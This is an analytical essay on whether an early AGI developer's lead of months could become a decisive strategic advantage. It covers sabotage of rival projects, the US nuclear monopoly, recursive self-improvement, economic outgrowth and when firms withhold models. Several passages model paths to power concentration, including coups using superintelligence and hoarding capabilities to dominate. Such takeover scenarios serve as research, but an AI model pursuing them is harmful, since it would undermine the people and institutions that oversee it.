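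Governments are probably less dismissive of AI than they were. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if it believed that losing meant subjugation. Leaders probably now take AI seriously as a source of national strength but still don't see it as a reason for war.

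Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to turn the threat of attack into a policy. Under this policy, called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, starting with covert means and using missiles only as a last resort. The idea is that no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect to be sabotaged.

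The proposal depends on sabotage continuing to work. If AI helps developers repair their software and watch their buildings, missiles may be the only option left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre. Attacks on large sites would also do little to stop progress in algorithms, which over time would let developers reach the same capability with smaller, less visible clusters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not stop it permanently.

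The possibility of preventive attack also supports Christiano's conclusion, but for a different reason. As he said, a project close to a decisive advantage would face a threat from others, but the attacker could be a country that was behind in AI and had never built a slightly weaker AGI. The early developer would face the same danger. A government prepared to bomb the stronger project would have to decide six months earlier whether to bomb the weaker one, when it might not be able to tell how close the system was.

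### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union, or even to stop it from building its own. According to declassified US government figures, the American stockpile grew slowly at first.

| End of year | American nuclear weapons |
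|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

For most of this time the weapons were also hard to use. As late as 1948 the air force had only around 30 bombers modified to carry them, and those bombers needed bases overseas to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people took more than two days to assemble one bomb. The American armed forces had also shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.6 million by mid-1947, while the Soviet army was still large enough to threaten Western Europe.

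In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly three months later. Its stockpile more than tripled in 1949, so it had most of its bombs only near the end of its lead.

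Some people did want the United States to use its nuclear advantage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that the United States should destroy any non-allied country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech.

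American leaders had military reasons to reject preventive war, as the Harmon report shows, but many also found an unprovoked attack repugnant. NSC-68, the government's 1950 strategy review, rejected it on both grounds. American leaders also expected their lead to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A government that overestimates its lead by four years may put off using it until the lead is gone.

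American threats achieved little. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. It blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and continued the blockade after the United States sent bombers to Britain in response. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was largely a copy of it.

A six-month lead is an eighth as long as the American nuclear monopoly. But more could happen in six months after AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would contain five years of ordinary progress, slightly longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted. The American example suggests that even this might not be enough for a decisive advantage, particularly if factories and armies don't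 speed up along with research.

But the comparison is inexact in several ways, and some of the differences favour the early AGI developer. Bombs couldn't help make more bombs, whereas an AGI could plan its own production and write the software for other weapons. Its owner can copy it as soon as it works, as many times as the available chips allow. American officers in the 1940s also had poor information about where Soviet nuclear sites were, while large data centres are easy to see from space.

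Other differences make the AGI developer's position worse. China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not yet have. Even with the stolen bomb design, Soviet engineers needed years to produce plutonium, but a country that steals a finished model can run it as soon as it has enough chips. The case is strong evidence against the assumption that a large technical lead gives control over others by itself. It is weaker evidence about sabotage of a single project, because American leaders never seriously attempted that.

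### Firms and governments

Most of this reasoning concerns states, but private companies have built the leading AI systems. Christiano allowed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war. A firm six months ahead of a rival could not lawfully seize the rival's data centres, and it has no army to take them by force. It could break into the rival's computers, but its executives would risk criminal charges and the firm would risk losing most of its customers.

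A government might seize, regulate or partner with a firm that has a military lead. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers. The president's power to seize a firm outright is less certain. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in April 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. That was fast for a legal case, but a similar delay would use up almost a third of a six-month lead. Partnership would usually be quicker, and a firm might well agree to it if it expected to be seized otherwise.

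Katzke and Futerman worry about the reverse case, in which the firm or the few officials who control a superintelligence overpower their own state. They argue that a system that can defeat foreign armies would also make a successful coup far more likely. That is plausible if the system can act through software and persuasion alone. But if its advantage over foreign armies comes from better missiles and drones, the firm couldn't use that advantage in a coup, because it doesn't have those weapons. A firm with a slightly weaker AGI would still depend on its government for electricity, permits and the protection of its buildings.

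Who would threaten whom depends on where the early developer is. Because Chinese models trail American ones, an American developer close to a stronger AGI has little reason to fear a foreign government that got a slightly weaker one first. A foreign government that was behind might still sabotage the American project, and the US government could stop the project with a court order. A Chinese developer is in the position Christiano described, since the United States could have a comparable system months earlier. Even then, the US government would have to decide that delaying the Chinese project was worth the risk of war with a nuclear power.

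## Does going early lead to a decisive advantage or prevent one?

Whoever builds the slightly weaker AGI will go on to build the next system, and so will its rivals. Christiano expected many actors to be building such systems at the same time, so the strongest would be only slightly better than the others and give nobody a decisive strategic advantage. The early developer could instead pull ahead by putting its profits, its customers' data and the research its AI can do into the next system, finishing it sooner, and repeating the process until nobody can catch up.

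The second story could start with a small effect. Suppose the early system doubles the speed of its owner's research for six months, while everyone else's training methods improve 3x a year. The owner gains an extra factor of 1.7 in training efficiency. A rival that then spends twice as much on a training run ends up only about 15% ahead in effective compute. If the owner has earned enough in the meantime to match the rival's budget, it is 1.7 times ahead. But if it earned the money by selling the system to that rival, the rival's research sped up too, and the advantage disappears.

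### A few months in a fast-growing world

Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if Christiano is right that takeoff will be slow. He put at least a 30% chance on one project being able to do so in the future Christiano described, which is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first applied the chess rating scale to war. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and he claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country would have been at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If history speeds up by a factor of 10 to 100, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of between three years and about four months.

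Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and the example has problems. The German army of 1939 needed fuel and parts that the world of 1910 could hardly have supplied. He also compared whole countries, whereas an AI project 30 years ahead still belongs to a country with ordinary factories and an ordinary army.

Kokotajlo imagined a leader whose advantage narrows from a year to six months midway through takeoff, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches his threshold of 30 years only if the world is moving at least 60 times as fast as it did then.

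His second step explained how a project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. In his model, each project either publishes the new ideas it finds or keeps them secret. Suppose the rest of the world finds and publishes 30 ideas a year, while the leader finds 10 and keeps them all secret. The leader can use all 40, so after nine years it is 90 ideas ahead of everyone else, even though it found only a quarter of the total. A second project that keeps slightly fewer ideas secret falls further behind the leader every year.

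Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to erase the leader's advantage, because leaks and spying depend on people in human institutions, which won't become 100 times faster just because research does. A coalition of the other projects could shut the leader out, but he thought it would be hard to form, since AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also thought investors would support a secretive project for years, and pointed out that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

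Money is a bigger problem now than it was in 2019. Anthropic spends about ten times that much on compute in a single quarter, and largely pays for it by selling its systems. A project that sells nothing has less to spend on chips, and if AI is making the economy boom, its backers will soon be poorer than those of projects that do. A government could avoid this by taxing the extra growth and using the proceeds to fund a secret project. A company could keep its revenue by selling access to its systems while keeping its methods secret, as search engines do, though rivals could still learn something from those systems through distillation.

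### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later corrected his argument because it treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Ninety hoarded ideas give a three-year lead if rivals find 30 ideas a year. If research becomes ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas give a lead of about four months.

The leader's research also speeds up, but not enough to restore its lead quickly. In the example, it would now add 100 secret ideas a year instead of 10. After a year it would have 190, which rivals could match in a little under eight months. It would need more than eight years at the new speed to regain its three-year lead, and the takeoff would probably be over by then. A lead in time therefore shrinks when most progress is public, because public ideas speed up everyone and the leader's old secrets become a small part of what there is to know.

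If every project instead hoards its discoveries, the second project can build only on its own and has to take the leader's steps one at a time. If it is three years behind, it will go through the same acceleration three years later, so the lead stays at three years. But the gap in ideas grows as research speeds up, from 90 when the leader finds 30 a year to 900 once it finds 300 a year.

It is unclear whether a decisive advantage depends on the leader's lead in ideas or its lead in time. If the leader's secrets include a way to switch off an enemy's missiles, the number of ideas counts, and it hardly matters that the enemy would have found the same trick four months later. But if the leader has to build a new kind of weapon and train people to use it, four months may be too short however many ideas it has. Faster manufacturing would help, but it may not speed up as much as research.

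### What a fixed lag does

Suppose everyone hoards, and the follower reaches each level of capability d years after the leader. If capability grows exponentially at rate g, the leader's level at time t is e^(gt) and the follower's is e^(g(t−d)), so the leader is always e^(gd) times as capable. If capability doubles every year and the lag is six months, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable.

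If better AI speeds up AI research, growth may be faster than exponential. A common way to represent this is to make capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower's capability is proportional to 1/(T − t + d), so the ratio is now 1 + d/(T − t), which rises as T approaches. For a six-month lag it looks like this:

| Time left until T | Leader's capability relative to the follower's | Time the leader needs to double its capability |
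|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 months |
| 2 months | 4 | 1 month |
| 18 days | 11 | 9 days |

The lag is six months in every row. The leader hasn't become any better at staying ahead, but each month now contains more progress.

This is a toy model, since nothing can become infinitely capable, and it would stop holding well before T for several reasons. The last column shows one of them. A developer that needs weeks or months for a training run can't double its system's capability in nine days unless it finds another way to improve the system. A lack of chips would have a similar effect. Better training methods may also be of little use without larger runs to apply them to.

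Suppose growth stops when the leader has 100 times the capability it had five years before T. The leader reaches that level 18 days before T, when it is 11 times as capable as the follower, its largest lead. The follower catches up six months later, so the leader's advantage is large but temporary. In total, the leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for about 11 months, and at least five times as capable for four and a half months.

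Diminishing returns would also stop the ratio from rising if the remaining problems got harder quickly enough to slow growth to exponential. If capability grew by only the same amount each year, the ratio from a six-month lag would fall over time, to 1.11 after five years and 1.05 after ten.

A shorter lag makes the effect start later. The usual time between changes of leader suggests that developers are only about seven weeks apart. With that lag, the leader becomes 11 times as capable as the follower only five days before T, and by then the formula has almost certainly stopped applying.

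### How much of a follower's progress is copied?

The lag won't stay fixed if followers copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower's speed as a + δG, where a is the progress it makes by itself, G is its distance from the leader, and δ measures how easily ideas spread. A follower moves faster when it is far behind, because it has more to copy, and slows down as it gets closer.

A lead can therefore last longer than the original lag. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times that lag to catch up, where u is the follower's initial speed from copying divided by its speed from its own work. The paper takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. With a six-month lead, a 12-month catch-up time implies that u is about 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's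 initial speed comes from copying.

A leader that could stop all copying would then gain a great deal, because the same follower would move at about a fifth of its former speed and need two and a half years to reach the point where the leader had stopped. But nobody has measured the 80% directly. It falls to 58% if the lead is eight months and rises to 94% if it is four, and all three figures depend on the forecasters' guess of 12 months.

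Test results suggest that laggards catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that 10 of the 12 AI developers studied improved most in the categories where they trailed the frontier. The leader's advantage over the models ranked 10th, 20th and 50th also narrowed. Some of this may be chance, since a developer with an unluckily low score in one category will tend to do better there next time. The rankings also leave out any stronger systems that developers have not released.

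Chips may matter more than ideas for staying ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to growth in training compute, which rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 in its data. Developers' own methods and publicly shared ones contributed only modestly. If so, no developer can keep a lead for long through better methods alone. It also needs a rapidly growing supply of chips, which rivals can't copy. The paper also found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary, so ideas may spread more slowly than people often assume.

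In the second story, then, a developer can protect its lead by spending its early profit on scarce chips that its competitors would otherwise have used, rather than saving it. But its competitors can raise money too, and investors will be keen to fund them after seeing one developer make a fortune.

### Does AI speed up its developers' research enough?

The fixed-lag model gives a growing ratio only if AI research accelerates by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the effect would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep it going without any increase in human researchers or training compute. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

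- how much faster training methods improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when training methods improve

They set the first at 1, because methods and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. They estimated the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The second then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

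Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6, and it plays much the same role as the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

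Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4% per point.

Other assumptions make the gain per point larger. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points instead of being spread over 16, it would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold. If methods improve 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3x, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than 3x. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew 6x a year and methods improved 3x, the threshold would rise to about 25%.

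So the calculation is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold developers are on. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) listed many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power for experiments. METR did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and said an extended and rapid acceleration remained possible.

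Developers use a lot of AI in their research. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, or roughly $150,000 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer merges per day have increased eightfold since 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. None of these figures directly measures how fast research is progressing. For example, an engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

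AI agents working alone have had less impressive results. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. It estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, worth around $2,500, on each 1% gain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. That $10,000 would have paid people for about a 4% gain, but the agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

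In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves the rest to people. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found when they left agents to do research alone. Such an agent gives its owner a burst of progress that ends when the easy problems run out.

A burst can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computation. If AI eliminates nearly all the computation in one stage but can't improve the other, training becomes at most twice as efficient. The leader would get this gain only once, and a rival with a similar tool could soon match it.

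If AI could do every part of the research, the effect would be much larger. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that each step towards full automation brings a greater speed-up than the one before. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job takes half as long. At 90% it takes a tenth of the time, and at 95% a twentieth. A developer that goes from 90% to 95% a few months before its rivals would double its speed relative to theirs. The paper quotes frontier companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself."

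*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands these companies employ now. But researchers also need computers for their experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. AI researchers would run on the same chips, so each one added would leave less capacity for experiments.

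In 2025, forecasters doubted that any of this would happen soon. METR asked them about the growth of effective compute. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate predictions) gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the recent evidence, and a smaller acceleration could still change who leads.

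### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how a country could gain a decisive advantage without an attack, by becoming so much richer than the others that they can no longer resist it. Economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative sizes, so the American economy would stay eight times as large as the British one. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more workers and may grow faster. Davidson represents this with an equation of the same form as the 1/(T − t) model. A larger economy then follows the same curve as a smaller one but reaches each size earlier, so a lead in size is equivalent to a lead in time.

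Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the rest of the world traded freely among themselves, they would be the bigger economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore has to reach 50% first. Davidson thinks leading in AI could get it there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which is now one to three.) America and its allies together already produce more than half.

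No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. Cutting off trade might reduce output to a third of its previous level for a while. If the economy later doubles in weeks, the leader would soon make up the loss.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leading country's technology. AI that can do cognitive work will be most valuable in combination with factories, machines and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and the new robots would be built in Germany. To keep other countries behind, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort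 to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely be an American-led bloc extending its current controls on chip exports.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that engineers who take apart an imported robot to copy it still work at human speed, even if its designers have become 100 times as fast. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a design ought to speed up as much as inventing one. It turned out that Kokotajlo was assuming the leader's rivals had far weaker AI, while Davidson expected a German firm, for example, to use American or Chinese systems that were nearly as good.

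They then tried to work out how much weaker a rival's AI would be after a six-month lag, using *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Kokotajlo had helped to write. Davidson estimated that in such a scenario a six-month lead could mean about a million times more effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a German firm using the weaker AI might be too slow to catch up.

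Davidson still expected the laggards to get another chance, because software can't improve forever, and once it stalls, everyone will soon have about equally good AI. If it then takes many years to build robots and factories, other countries have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software and building phases to overlap, so that by the time a rival had good enough AI, the leader would already own more than half of the useful machinery. They disagreed mainly about how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson found it hard to know whether the world's stock of machines could double in less than three months so soon after the software stalled.

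Kokotajlo made the stronger claim that even a small country like Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead. He first considered a case in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, but he dropped it because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. He therefore accepted that a large enough advantage in chips could offset a six-month lead.

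Existing companies might also have bargaining power over the leader. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the second developer. Davidson thinks the leader might therefore have to share much of its gain. Kokotajlo expected the leader to find a way around this, for example by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or stealing its data.

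A single AI company would have a harder time than a country. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month, or about every three weeks to do it in six months. Davidson's earlier estimate for the period just after AGI was one doubling a year, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that he should have considered the much stronger AI that would follow a burst of software progress. This makes the scenario more plausible, but he still considers it unlikely.

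Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, explain how the concentration of power depends on what AI accelerates. If AI improves only its own software, one company can do everything in its own data centres, and power is likely to end up with one company or country. AI might also improve chip design, or speed up the whole chain of production, including the factories. Speeding up the whole chain would involve many industries in many countries, so it would spread power more widely.

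### When each story holds

If AI research never accelerates by itself, few other conditions have to hold for developers to stay nearly equal. A six-month lag then continues to matter about as much as before, or somewhat less, whether or not anyone keeps secrets. The leader may still earn more and buy more chips, but its rivals only have to keep up with a steady pace.

If research does accelerate, developers will remain nearly equal only if the lag between them is short, or if followers can copy and buy what the leader makes. The profit incentive helps followers, because a developer that goes early to make money has to sell its system, and its customers will include competitors or their suppliers.

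For an early lead to become a decisive advantage, the acceleration must last long enough to turn a lead of months into a large difference in ability. Rivals must be unable to copy the leader's methods or rent equally good systems, and the leader must have enough chips to benefit from its ideas. The advantage will probably shrink once progress slows, so the leader must use it before then to gain something that lasts, such as most of the world's factories. Other governments, some of them nuclear powers, may try to stop it.

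The record so far fits the near-equal story. The leader on Epoch AI's index has changed often, which is good evidence that the lag between the top developers is short. But the record is little help in judging the second story, because it doesn't show how much a short lag would matter in an acceleration that hasn't happened yet.

Governments could also change the conditions. If the American government merged the country's leading developers into one project and stopped it from selling abroad, the leader would lose its closest rivals, gain their chips, and become harder for everyone else to copy. But the project would also lose most of its foreign revenue, so taxpayers would have to pay for the next training run.

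## When would a developer hold a system back instead of releasing it?

A developer that trains a slightly weaker AGI six months early doesn't have to sell it. It can keep the system for its own staff, sell it to a short list of customers, sell everyone a version that refuses certain requests, or sell only an older model. It can also publish what an unreleased model produces. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a publicly available proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

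Developers normally use a new system themselves before they sell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, staff train and test a model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment other people and organisations get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. A developer deciding whether to hold a system back is therefore mostly deciding how long to keep it in internal deployment.

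### What a developer gains by waiting

The obvious use for a withheld system is to help build the next one, but a developer can do that while also selling the system. Withholding it therefore helps only if serving customers would use chips that the research needs, or if rivals would also benefit from the system.

When chips are scarce, each copy of the system that serves customers leaves one fewer for research. But the first thousand copies doing research are probably worth more to a developer than the last thousand, so once enough chips go to research, another chip is worth more serving customers. A chip shortage is therefore a good reason to charge high prices or limit sales, but rarely a reason to sell nothing.

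Rivals can copy a released system through distillation or use it to speed up their research. Anthropic tried to prevent both without withholding the model. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with tasks such as designing AI chips and building the systems that spread a training run over many machines. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that this "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic could make an answer less useful without the user seeing the restriction, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining part of it. It expected this to affect a small percentage of users.

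Fear of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold a system, since a criminal can't use a model that nobody outside the company can reach. Withholding does less to prevent accidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's account, notes that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. An unreleased model may therefore have access to more of its developer's systems than a released one.

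The law can also delay or prevent a release. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. A developer that keeps a model internal still has some legal duties, because California's act also covers catastrophic risks from internal use. Sometimes the developer doesn't make the decision. On its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic lists an announcement that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was unavailable. It also lists a later announcement that export controls had ended and that, with the US government's approval, the company had restored access for a set of American organisations.

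### What it gives up

A developer that sells nothing has to find the money for its next training run elsewhere. Without sales, Anthropic would have to ask investors for the roughly $70 billion it owes for computing over the next year. They might agree after seeing a private demonstration, but that would only show what the system can do on tasks its developer has picked, not what thousands of customers will pay for.

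If a developer holds back its best system, customers may build their software around a competitor's, and the developer gets no usage data from them. Staff who are paid in stock will want a release, and some of them presumably also want people to use what they have built.

A typical lead also lasts only about seven weeks. A developer that waits longer will often find that a competitor is already selling an equally good system, so it can no longer charge as much as it could have at the start.

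Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motives, but a developer that waits in such a market will probably lose both customers and funding.

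### A condition for withholding

For a developer that cares only about its own gain, these considerations reduce to a comparison:

A developer would hold a system back if the expected benefit of withholding it were greater than the profit forgone plus the expected loss from being overtaken by a rival. The expected benefit is the added chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, multiplied by the value of that advantage to the developer.

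A developer that holds a system back gives up the same additional profit as in the break-even condition, but the cost of training no longer counts because the developer has already paid it.

Suppose that withholding a system would cost a developer $20 billion in profit and that a decisive advantage would be worth $10 trillion to it. Ignoring the risk that a rival overtakes it, the developer should withhold the system if doing so raises its chance of a decisive advantage by more than 0.2 percentage points. If there is a 50% chance that a rival releases an equally good system first and takes customers worth $160 billion (a little over a tenth of Anthropic's value in November 2026), the expected cost rises by $80 billion to $100 billion, and the threshold rises to one percentage point.

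| Total cost of withholding | Prize worth $10 trillion | Prize worth $1 trillion | Prize worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.2 points | 2 points | 20 points |
| $100 billion | 1 point | 10 points | 100 points |
| $300 billion | 3 points | 30 points | never worthwhile |

Nobody can estimate the chance of a decisive advantage to within 0.2 percentage points, so withholding is a harder choice than the top left figure suggests. Kokotajlo's estimate for the future that Christiano described was "at least 30%", and reasonable people would put it at a tenth of that or twice as high. The prize is so large that a developer that wants to withhold can always find a small probability that justifies it. The inequality is therefore more useful for working out what a developer would have to believe to withhold than for deciding whether it should.

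Investors weaken the case for waiting. If the prize is five years away and they expect a return of 20% a year, $10 trillion is worth about $4 trillion today, which raises the threshold only from 0.2 to 0.5 points. More importantly, a firm without sales may be unable to pay for its next training run. Withholding would then lower its chance of a decisive advantage, and no prize would be large enough to justify it. Google is less exposed to this problem because it can pay for AI out of its advertising business.

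A company also probably couldn't collect the prize. It couldn't distribute control of the world to its shareholders, and its government would probably tax the gains or take control of the system. If a developer expects to keep 1% of $10 trillion, its prize is $100 billion, so the threshold is 20 points even if no rival overtakes it. But money may be the wrong measure. An AI company's founders might care mostly about stopping someone worse from winning, and they could value that far more than anything they would be paid.

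Rivals can make the same calculation. Suppose two equally good developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth $10 trillion. If only A withholds its system, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 billion, and B's chance falls by the same amount. After giving up $20 billion in profit, A is $30 billion better off. If B withholds too, the two gains cancel, and each developer is $20 billion worse off than if neither had withheld.

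B could instead keep selling and win some of A's customers. Selling is better for B if those customers bring in more than $30 billion in extra profit, which B can earn only if it has enough chips to serve them. So one developer may sell while the other withholds, or both may withhold and end up worse off than if both had sold. If B wins A's customers, it can also spend their money on catching up, so A gains less than half a point from its secrecy.

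A developer can reconsider the choice every month. If withholding a system for six months costs $20 billion, one more month costs about $3.3 billion and is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even 0.03 points. The expected loss to a rival is small while the nearest competitor is far behind, and grows as that competitor gets closer. The developer might therefore withhold its system while it has a comfortable lead, then release it just before a competitor matches it.

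### A fictional leader that sells its second-best system

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, describes a company called OpenBrain that uses a system called Agent-1 for its own research while the public can buy only the older Agent-0. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. With Agent-1's help, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half.

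OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once several competing systems, including an open-weight one, match or exceed Agent-0. Later it adds a version that costs a tenth as much. By then it is training Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, but doesn't sell it. In mid-2027, as other American companies catch up with its earlier work, OpenBrain sells a smaller and cheaper relative of Agent-3 instead of Agent-3 itself.

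In this story, withholding a system becomes more attractive over time. Six months of using Agent-1 gives OpenBrain nine months' worth of algorithmic progress, a gain of three months, while six months of using Agent-2 gives it 18 months' worth, a gain of a year. Agent-1 also brings in revenue while OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, so the company forgoes only the difference between the profit Agent-2 would have earned and what Agent-1 earns.

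OpenBrain would get most of this research benefit even if it sold Agent-2, but keeping the system secret also stops competitors from buying the same help. In the story, secrecy keeps Agent-2 from American companies but not from China, whose spies steal it.

A real leader would have less time to follow this strategy. If its nearest competitor is seven weeks behind, it has a tool like Agent-2 to itself for only seven weeks. In that time it would gain 14 extra weeks of algorithmic progress, which would still triple its lead. But this requires a system that triples the pace of research, and the evidence that current systems come close to that is poor.

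If developers behaved like OpenBrain, Christiano would be right that somebody sells a slightly weaker system before the strongest one takes over. People outside these companies would still be misled about how capable AI had become, because the gap between the systems they could buy and the one the leader was using would widen as progress sped up.

### Waiting until it is safe

Yudkowsky had a different reason to expect a developer to hold its system back. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that people with "any sense whatsoever" would hold off on merely transforming the world until they were ready to do something that prevents it from ending. He thought an AI able to overcome institutional resistance could also improve itself explosively if given more computation, and its developers would be relying on it not to do so. On this view, a developer that understood its system would not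 be tempted to release it, even for absurd profits.

Holding back works only if everyone else who can build such a system also holds back. Suppose five developers can build one, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back in each six-month period. The chance that all five hold back is 59% for six months and 35% for a year. Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem, writing that if the next step takes much longer than six months, or if other people have the same technology, "somebody else will build an AI" that improves itself without limit.

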